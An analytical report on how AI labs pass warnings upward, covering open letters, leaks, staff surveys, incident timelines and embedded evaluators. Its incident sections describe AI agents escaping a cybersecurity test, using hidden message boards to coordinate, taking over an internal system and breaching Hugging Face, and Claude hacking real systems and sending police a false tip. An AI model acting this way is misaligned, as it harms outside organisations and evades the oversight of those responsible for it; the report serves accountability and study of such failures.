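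In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared the consequences of using their names, though four is a small number.

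### The July 2026 letter

The largest open letter so far, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

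Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed carries little risk, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that staff feel free to disagree. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That letter was a better test because the signers were telling their employers what to do while the companies were reportedly negotiating with the military.

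The number of anonymous signers on the July letter is one useful clue. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), when 267 of its 1,134 signers (24 percent) were anonymous, even though senior leaders had signed by name. Some anonymous signers may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid strangers online or trouble with a visa.

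Researchers could compare the share of signers at each lab who stayed anonymous. Unlike the number of signatures, this share doesn't depend directly on how many people a lab employs. Anthropic had 533 signers on the first day, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, but these counts mean little unless researchers know how many employees at each lab saw the letter.

Seventy signers left comments, which reveal more than the totals. A named Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. An Anthropic employee wrote that the pace of AI pressures labs to cut corners on safety. Neither described a specific warning or what happened to it, so their comments show that some staff will criticise the industry in public, but not whether managers listen to them.

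### A resignation and a news report

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes it less likely that he was promoting Anthropic's shares, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

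*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race. If he is right, more information might help OpenAI, but Anthropic's main problem is what it does with information it already has. Coxon is one of the few people who can compare two labs from the inside, but he is only one witness. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in future.

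Two current Anthropic employees then agreed with much of what he had said: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

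Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. A researcher who measured dissent by media coverage would have recorded a sudden crisis at Anthropic in September, even though much of the change was in the size of the audience.

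In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom may have worked elsewhere. Two dozen is only about 3 percent of 863, the number of employees of the two companies who signed the July letter on its first day. The article is good evidence that employees are having this argument, but it can't show how many are on each side.

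### Does concern rise with seniority?

In his reply to Coxon, Marks wrote of AI developers: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Feynman found the reverse at NASA, where managers thought a disaster far less likely than engineers did. If Marks is right, the labs' leaders already know the bad news, and the problem is how they act on it. He says they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise win.

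An anonymous hotline does little for a lab whose executives are already more worried than the employees who would use it. A record of which decisions changed after a warning would be a more useful measure.

Marks's remark may not settle the matter, because he gives an impression rather than data and can only compare the concern that people express. Junior staff could be just as worried as senior staff but feel less free to say so. People who joined a lab early may also have done so because they already feared AI, and have since been promoted.

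Several employees among Mills's sources, however, said that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. Both accounts may be true if Marks meant senior researchers and Mills's sources meant top management, or if employees judge executives by their actions rather than their fears. The comparison is harder still because, according to Coxon, executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose milder words for the press.

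A more basic problem is that someone can be concerned about AI in general without knowing about a particular fault. An executive who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent may still not know that the engineer's cyberattack test had the wrong setting. To distinguish whether the release executive heard bad news from whether the lab acted on it, a lab could list last quarter's findings that called for a decision, then check which ones the executive knew about in time and which ones led to a change. The figures below are invented.

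| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that called for a decision | 20 | 20 |
| Findings the executive heard about in time | 18 | 7 |
| Findings the executive acted on | 6 | 6 |

Both labs acted on 30 percent of the findings, so they may look the same from outside. But Lab A's executive acted on a third of the findings that reached them, while Lab B's acted on six out of seven. Lab A needs someone with the power to overrule the executive, and Lab B needs better channels for getting findings to its executive.

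Staff lower down can also know about a problem without being able to do anything about it. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance and other industries. The engineers readily identified risks and the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority and support to put those safeguards in place. The study isn't specific to AI labs, but it is another reason not to assume that a lab will act on the dangers its staff understand.

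### Openness or blocked routes

The same post on X could come from someone whose lab tolerates criticism or from someone who has given up on being heard inside. Several facts about the dissenter would help to tell which:

- whether they raised the concern internally first, and what answer they got
- whether they still work at the lab, and still have the same responsibilities a year later
- whether they used their own name
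- whether the lab could easily replace them

Hubinger and Marks criticised their industry by name while working at Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates at least some dissent from people in their position. To classify Coxon's resignation, a researcher would need to know whether he took his worries to Anthropic's leaders and how they replied.

How easily a lab could replace an employee matters because top researchers have unusual power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition has pushed pay for a few of them into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies largely let them say what they like on X. Staff say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, and its president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. So top researchers' dissent may well change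 decisions. But a company that tolerates criticism from a scientist it needs to keep may treat a junior tester or a contractor quite differently.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company can have good reasons to do this, particularly if the information would help someone steal or misuse a model. But other staff may not know the details, and may become more cautious about speaking even if the dismissals were fair.

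### Leaks and whistleblowers

Leaks are as ambiguous as public dissent, and they also depend on journalists. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which anonymous insiders disclosed problems related to AI safety or AI company leadership. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None concern Google DeepMind, which could mean that it has fewer problems, that its staff are more loyal or more afraid, or that reporters have fewer contacts there.

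The cases also vary too much for a count to be useful. One is about delays in building data centres, and another relies on a former Pentagon official rather than an employee of the company. The most relevant cases describe what happened to warnings. Former employees said that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned management that their AI tools could be used to make sexual images of children. Separately, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days.

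A fall in leaks wouldn't necessarily mean that staff have fewer problems to leak about, because a lab can also reduce leaks by tracing them. According to the same collection, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to identify who had access to the leaked information.

Research on whistleblowers in other industries gives some idea of who comes forward. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled notable cases between 1978 and 2020 from public lists. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive, though often alongside others. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it.

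There was evidence of retaliation against 17 of these 30 whistleblowers, and three more cases were unclear, so the retaliation rate in the sample is between 57 and 67 percent. Famous cases are probably not typical, however. The sample also leaves out people who noticed wrongdoing and kept quiet, who matter most for measuring whether bad news travels upward.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem. That may be prompt for a fraud that lasts three years, but it may be too slow for an AI lab, which could release several models in a year.

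### Surveys of lab staff

A survey can reach people who would never resign or call a journalist. AIWI is running one with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. As of December 2026, AIWI does not appear to have published results.

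An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without finding out who the respondents are. AIWI says it uses four checks:

- It recruits through routes that give some indication of where a person works.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It removes answers that contradict each other.

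These checks should stop casual pranksters, but a former employee could probably pass them. The checks may also worry the people AIWI most wants to reach. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page but later says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. That may be harmless, but an employee who fears being traced would want a clearer explanation.

AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, which removes one motive for loyal staff to give flattering answers. But every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for, so the survey may provide little information about any single lab. Because the invitation is open, the response rate is also hard to calculate.

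*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. As reasons, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

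The 82 percent is close to the 85 percent that Milliken and colleagues found among employees in other industries, so it may be less alarming than it sounds. The question also combines three kinds of concern, so someone who didn't correct an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is a much wider group than AI lab staff, and the result depends on the quality of the agency's sample. Quoting it as the rate of silence at Anthropic or OpenAI would be a mistake.

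### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

Anthropic surveyed its staff to help judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Sixteen people answered a question about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the results to argue that the danger was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in those results.

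The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1 percent, or letting people write any percentage. According to the survey's introduction, Anthropic would also use the survey to help rule a risk level in or out, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage staff to understate what the model could do.

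Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then said none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR said the accurate result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing.

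METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it received only summaries. Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers still biases the survey, because it can reduce the number of alarming answers but not increase it. Anthropic could have avoided this by also questioning some of the people who gave reassuring answers.

Sixteen answers are also too few to rule much out. Even if the 16 were a random sample and none were worried, up to 17 percent of all staff could be, since a sample of 16 would still miss all the worried staff about 5 percent of the time (0.83¹⁶). If five of the 16 were worried, the 95 percent confidence interval for all staff would run from about 14 to 56 percent. METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. In its summary, METR said the survey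 provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### What the missing answers could hide

Suppose an AI lab invites all 500 of its staff to a survey, 40 percent respond, and 70 percent of those say they feel safe raising concerns. By the limits used for BP's survey, the true share for all staff lies between

0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent

and

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 88 percent

A lab could meet the Future of Life Institute's standard by reporting that "70 percent of respondents feel safe", but nearly three quarters of its staff might not feel safe, because the figure excludes people who didn't respond. With the same 70 percent, the lab would need a response rate above 71 percent to be sure that at least half of its staff felt safe (0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714).

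If only 30 percent of the people who didn't respond feel safe, for example, the true share is 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46 percent. The limits are wider for open surveys. If 200 of 10,000 eligible people answered, the limits would be about 1 and 99 percent.

A lab can narrow the limits by following up intensively with a small random sample of the people who didn't respond. Suppose an outside researcher picks 30 of the 300 non-respondents at random and persuades 24 to answer, of whom nine feel safe. Depending on the six who still refuse, between nine and 15 of the 30 feel safe, or 30 to 50 percent. The limits for the whole lab are then 46 and 58 percent, though chance could add about ten points either way. The researcher has to know who responded, but can keep that list separate from the answers.

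### Results for small teams

Staff are less likely to answer honestly if their manager can work out who said what. A lab should therefore publish no results for groups below a minimum size, which the Baker Panel set at 15 at BP.

The rule has to cover groups whose results readers can work out by subtraction. Suppose 12 people in a department of 20 say they feel safe, and the lab also publishes the result for the department's largest team, where 12 out of 16 say so. Readers can then tell that none of the other four said they feel safe. If everyone in a group gives the same answer, the total reveals what each person said, however large the group is.

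If a lab reports survey results only for groups above a minimum size, it leaves out the small teams that may matter most. According to AIWI's list of leaks, xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025, too few for any sensible threshold to allow a separate result. A lab could combine the results of small safety teams from different departments, or pool results from several surveys. It could also let an outside researcher see the team results and tell the board which departments need attention, without passing on the figures.

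### Letting a coin protect the answer

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even from whoever runs the survey. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. A suitable question would be "In the past year, have you kept quiet about a safety problem because you feared the consequences?"

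Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession or a coin toss, but the coin's effect on the total is predictable. If π is the true share of people who kept quiet and λ is the share who answer "yes", then

λ = 1/2 + π/2

and so

π = 2λ − 1

If 60 percent answer "yes", the true share who kept quiet is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 20 percent. Out of every 100 people, about 50 say "yes" because of the coin, and about ten of those also kept quiet. Another ten say "yes" because they kept quiet. A person who answers "yes" therefore has a 20 in 60, or one in three, chance of having kept quiet, compared with one in five for staff as a whole. A "no" shows that the person did not keep quiet, so the question has to be worded so that "yes" is the answer people would want to hide.

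This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents and an estimate of 20 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 19 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 39 percent. If people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be eight points. The lab would need six times as many respondents to match that, so the method is suitable for a whole lab but useless for a team of ten.

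The method also depends on people following the instructions, and some will be unwilling to say "yes" to something they didn't do. If one in ten of those who toss heads says "no" anyway, the share of "yes" answers falls to 55 percent and the estimate to 10 percent, half the true figure. The lab should explain the method carefully and test it first on a question whose answer the lab already knows.

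### Asking what happened last time

Better protection doesn't help if the question is vague. "Do you feel safe raising concerns?" asks people to predict how others would react, and their answers may depend on their mood or on what they think a good employee would say. Questions about events are better:

1. In the past six months, did you notice a problem with a model or a test that someone more senior needed to know about?
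2. The last time this happened, whom did you tell, and how many days later?
3. What did they do about it?
4. Did anything change before the release or other decision that the problem affected?
5. If you told nobody, what stopped you?

The engineer with the misconfigured cyberattack test might well say "yes" when asked about feeling safe. But when asked about the last event, the engineer would say that they reported the fault within an hour and that the lab released the model without fixing it. Unlike a feeling, this account could be checked against the lab's messages and release dates.

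The answers also show where warnings stop. Suppose that of 200 respondents, 80 noticed a problem, 60 of them told someone, 24 heard what became of it, and 15 saw something change in time. A campaign to encourage speaking up would address the 20 people who told no one, but 36 told someone and heard nothing back.

Asking people about the most recent event, rather than the worst or most memorable one, makes it harder for them to choose a story that supports their general opinion of the lab. They may still misremember dates or forget minor problems, so the question should cover a short period.

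A description of a specific event can identify the person who gives it, even in a large group. The lab should therefore receive only totals for each type of answer, while an outside researcher keeps the details. AIWI and Coventry University could run such a survey at one lab if the lab invited all its staff and told the two organizations how many people it had invited. The survey would then be as independent as other outside surveys, but with a known response rate like an internal one.

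## Following disclosed incidents at AI labs

An incident timeline is a dated record of who learned of a problem, when, and what they did next. Unlike most surveys, which measure how people feel about passing on bad news, it shows how they handled a particular piece of it. The Columbia investigators built a timeline from logs, emails and meeting transcripts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published enough about several of their failures for outsiders to build partial timelines.

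### Seven dates

For each incident, an assessor needs the date when:

1. the problem began
2. an automated system first flagged it
3. the first person noticed it
4. the first manager able to act heard about it
5. senior leaders heard
6. the people affected heard
7. the public heard

The assessor should also note what each person decided, because otherwise a manager who heard about the problem and did nothing would look the same as one who acted. The gaps between the dates have different causes.

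| Interval | What a long one suggests |
|---|---|
| Start of the problem to automated signal | Weak monitoring |
| Automated signal to first person | Too many alerts, or nobody whose job is to read them |
| First person to first manager able to act | Fear, or doubt about whom to tell |
| That manager to senior leaders | Filtering, or a manager with the authority to settle the matter alone |
| Senior leaders to people affected | Legal caution, or difficulty working out who they are |
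| People affected to the public | A reluctance to disclose, or a slow investigation |

Only the third and fourth intervals measure how quickly information travels upward. A long delay before anyone notices a problem shows weak detection rather than a failure to report it, because staff can't report what they don't know.

Suppose the engineer's colleague misconfigured the cyberattack test on 1 May, the engineer noticed on 22 May, the lab released the model on 31 May, and the release executive found out on 4 June. Nobody noticed the mistake for the first 21 days, and better protection for people who speak up wouldn't have shortened that period. The other 13 days reflect how the lab handles warnings, and because of them the executive found out after the release instead of before it. An outsider who knew only the first and last dates would see a single delay of 34 days and might suspect a cover-up.

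### Five timelines with gaps

Four of the best-documented timelines come from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the first. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from about 50,000 people, many of them contractors, who used the company's platforms for collecting human feedback. The next two timelines concern cybersecurity tests in which Claude broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July and found a fourth in August. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the last timeline, in which Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

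The fifth timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026. In that incident, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A question mark in the table means the published accounts cited here give no date. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

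| | Filter gap | First three cyber incidents | Fourth cyber incident | Philadelphia tip | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem began | May 2025 | April (the earliest) | January | 18 July | May (first warning signs), 11 July (breach) |
| Automated signal | ? (logging was off) | 23 July | August | ? | 27 June |
| First person | ? (by April) | 23 July | August | ? | About 26 May |
| First manager able to act | ? (by April) | ? (by 23 July) | ? | ? | ? |
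| Senior leaders | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| People affected | No known victims | 27 July (two of three organisations) | ? | 7 October | 20 July |
| Public | 14 August | 30 July | After 31 August | 9 October | 21 July |

The row for senior leaders is blank. OpenAI reports that its teams briefed executives regularly once the response was under way, but doesn't give the date of the first briefing. An assessor can sometimes infer the latest possible date from what the company did. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, so someone with the authority to do that must have heard by then.

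OpenAI's timeline dates many of the agents' actions to the minute, but the first human observation only to "around the same time" as 26 May. The detail about the agents is useful for preventing another breach, but the timeline is little help in measuring how fast news travelled between people.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's account shows only that this team knew, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company knew in late May. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone else, or whom. The team may have kept quiet, told a manager who did nothing, or thought this was the sort of odd behaviour that turns up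 in tests.

The next warning is better documented. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. People understood at least the outline of the warning and let the activity continue.

On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline, fixed the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's developer. On-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was afraid to tell them. Staff who had already decided that the evaluation could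 continue may have seen nothing to escalate.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports, based on an OpenAI presentation, that the company cleared the message board by 6 July. This is hard to reconcile with leaders not knowing that the board existed. Engineers may have known what they were deleting while their leaders did not, which would be a failure of upward information flow. Or the engineers may have failed to notice the board and wiped it when they rebuilt the system. Their messages from that weekend would probably show which happened.

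OpenAI believed it had solved the problem and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. In Westrum's terms, its solution was a local fix, because it addressed the weakness but not the agents' tendency to look for another. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

This time the failure was in detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not find out for a week that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Whoever asked presumably did not know that OpenAI's agents were involved. An alert on 19 July led staff to make the connection on 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

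So the case includes an unheeded warning, a finding that didn't reach the responsible leaders, and a week in which nobody noticed the breach. A single verdict on OpenAI's culture would hide these differences. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) doesn't supply the missing information, because it covers the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and not the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation.

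OpenAI has since set deadlines that an outsider could check. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. If the teams on call for a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the evaluation on 27 June, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had an alert two weeks before the breach, so requiring them to justify continuing may matter more than warning them earlier.

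### Problems that nobody noticed

Anthropic's four timelines mostly point to weak detection. The setting that turned off the biological filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. An executive who asked how many dangerous requests the filters had flagged on those platforms would have seen a reassuring zero. In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from its models as very low. It later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its rating for February to low.

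Anthropic reviewed the affected conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed that it didn't know about. The Next Web didn't report who discovered the gap. Whoever chose the setting may have known that it applied to contractors and assumed that managers knew too. The public record doesn't rule this out, so the conclusion that nobody noticed is provisional.

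In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models they weren't supposed to use and kept it for several weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and, once it knew, contained the incident within 90 minutes.

The cybersecurity incidents follow the same pattern. The earliest of the first three happened in April, 84 to 113 days before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic identified all three in one day, contacted the affected organisations three days later and published three days after that. It writes that the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. It gives dates for most of the steps after discovery but doesn't say which managers learned of the incidents, or when.

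Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the slow detection to the company's focus on monitoring elsewhere and its general practice of checking only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the event. The company also admits that, during training, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. Better detection would not have helped in those cases, because the warnings had already reached a person.

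The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The July search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had prompted the July search, which began two days later. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find any of the four incidents.

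It is unclear how quickly Anthropic told the police about the false Philadelphia tip after discovering it, because the date of discovery is missing. Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. If that is right, Anthropic took at least 62 days to discover the tip and at most 19 more to tell the police. Nineteen days would be slow compared with the three that Anthropic took in July, but this tip was less urgent because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

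### Later versions of the bad news

The public can hear of an incident before it gets an accurate account of it. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because Claude had said it believed the systems were part of a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour. In its later assessment, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing the systems were simulated, that Claude had acted recklessly, and that Anthropic's first account had relied too much on what Claude said.

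Anthropic says its early analysis was thin partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A lab that waited two months could have published the harsher version first and never needed a correction. An assessor should therefore keep every version with its date, and not count a correction in itself against a lab. It would be more worrying if a lab's staff had already reached the harsher conclusion when it published the milder one, and only internal drafts could show that.

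### Why the most open lab can look worst

Anthropic has four columns in the table and OpenAI has one, but this is weak evidence of which has more accidents. As with hospital error reports, the number depends on how hard people look for accidents and how much they disclose.

Meta's column would be almost empty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. We can't tell from this who at Meta knew, or when. Google DeepMind and xAI appear not to have given any comparable account. Former X and xAI employees described warnings about sexual images of children. Managers seem to have heard and ignored these warnings, but a timeline would need to include when they were given and how the managers replied.

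Selective disclosure distorts the delays as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a problem begins at a lab on the first day of each month from January to June. Staff notice three of the problems after 10 days and the other three after 200. At the end of June, the lab knows about only the first three, so its average delay appears to be 10 days. Once staff find the others, the average rises to 105 days, and the lab's record gets worse because its staff kept looking. In the same way, Anthropic's longest known delay for the cybersecurity incidents rose from less than four months to at least six when the company found the one from January.

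A fairer measure would be the share of problems that staff noticed within 30 days, calculated at least a year later. In the example that share is 50 percent, but at the end of June it would have looked like 100 percent. Assessors could also compare only what happened after the first person noticed, which depends less on how thoroughly the lab searched. Even then, labs face different circumstances. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the breach, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI therefore had less freedom to wait than Anthropic, whose victims had noticed nothing.

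Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages and documents, asked whether the draft of its August risk report left anything out, and published the answer. According to Claude's review, Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment, though it could have published an abstract version. The review also mentioned that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating, a kind of internal argument outsiders rarely hear about. Anthropic trained Claude, so the review was not an independent audit, but without it readers would have had little idea how much the missing incident mattered.

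Readers can still reasonably credit a lab for disclosing its mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi took the August report as moderately good news, because mistakes at least as bad seemed likely anyway and Anthropic did not have to reveal them all. That judgement depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

Incidents that outsiders find are a partial check on whether a lab's own disclosures are complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Fortune (2026) describes a report by independent researchers that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming website as a private message board for about two months. If a lab's disclosures regularly left out incidents that outsiders discovered, its silence about other matters would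 be less reassuring.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the advantage of not disclosing incidents. After Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had misused government websites, the White House decided to require reports from AI companies, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A rule like this can make every lab report what it finds, but a lab that monitors its models badly will still have less to report.

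### Records an outsider would need

To fill in the question marks, an assessor would need records that labs normally keep to themselves.

| Record | What it could date | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and paging logs | The first automated signal, and when someone acknowledged it | People acknowledge alerts without understanding them |
| Tickets | Who took charge, how serious they thought it was, and when they closed it | People may open a ticket days after they start work |
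| Chat messages and emails | The first person to know, and how the wording changed on the way up | People discuss sensitive matters aloud, and a lab may delete old messages |
| Meeting notes | What leaders heard and decided | The notes may omit the subject, as NASA's minutes omitted the foam strike |
| Drafts of public reports | What the lab knew but left out | A cut may protect a victim or a security secret |
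| Letters to those affected | When outsiders heard | They cover only the victims the lab could identify |

Three records would settle most of the uncertainty about the Hugging Face incident: the messages that the internal team sent in late May, the ticket for the alert of 27 June, and any notes of the decision to resume on 7 July. The assessor should ask the lab to preserve such records as soon as an incident becomes public. Access may still be difficult, because OpenAI's outside experts worked partly for its lawyers and the company might be able to claim legal privilege over some of their findings, as BP did over some of its papers.

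Records outside the lab can confirm some dates. Philadelphia's police found Claude's tip in their website's files, and Hugging Face published its own account of the breach four weeks before OpenAI's technical report. But Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, because some had asked it not to, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't ask most of them when Anthropic contacted them.

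The assessor should also ask for the alerts that no incident followed. Staff may have handled hundreds of alerts that month, so the one on 27 June may have been less obvious then than it looks now. If they had let similar evaluations continue fifty times without harm, the lab's rules were probably at fault. If they usually stopped an evaluation when agents behaved like this, the assessor should find out what was different that day, and whether anyone had a deadline.

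## Evaluators working inside AI labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. They could read the alert logs, tickets and drafts that outsiders need to complete an incident timeline. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's 16-person staff survey, has come closest to embedded evaluation at an AI lab. Its staff went to Anthropic to assess how dangerous the company's models were and how fast they were improving, not to measure culture. But some of their findings concern how information moves inside Anthropic, and their terms of access show what a study of culture could expect to see and publish.

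### Questions about a risk report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, sample data from earlier tests, and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the company's argument seemed to depend on, asked it to confirm them, and followed up on the answers in writing and in interviews with key staff.

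This questioning exposed a miscommunication inside Anthropic about training. A staff survey would probably have missed it, because people who pass on a mistake in good faith don't know they have anything to report. An outsider who asks several people the same factual question can notice that the answers differ.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. The question is worth asking, but a company can report only the concerns it has heard about, so its answer would miss employees who kept quiet.

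The review also gives a rough measure of how Anthropic responded to criticism. An earlier version raised 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version raised 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. If a is the number of new issues, the number of original issues that had gone is

23 − (12 − a) = 11 + a

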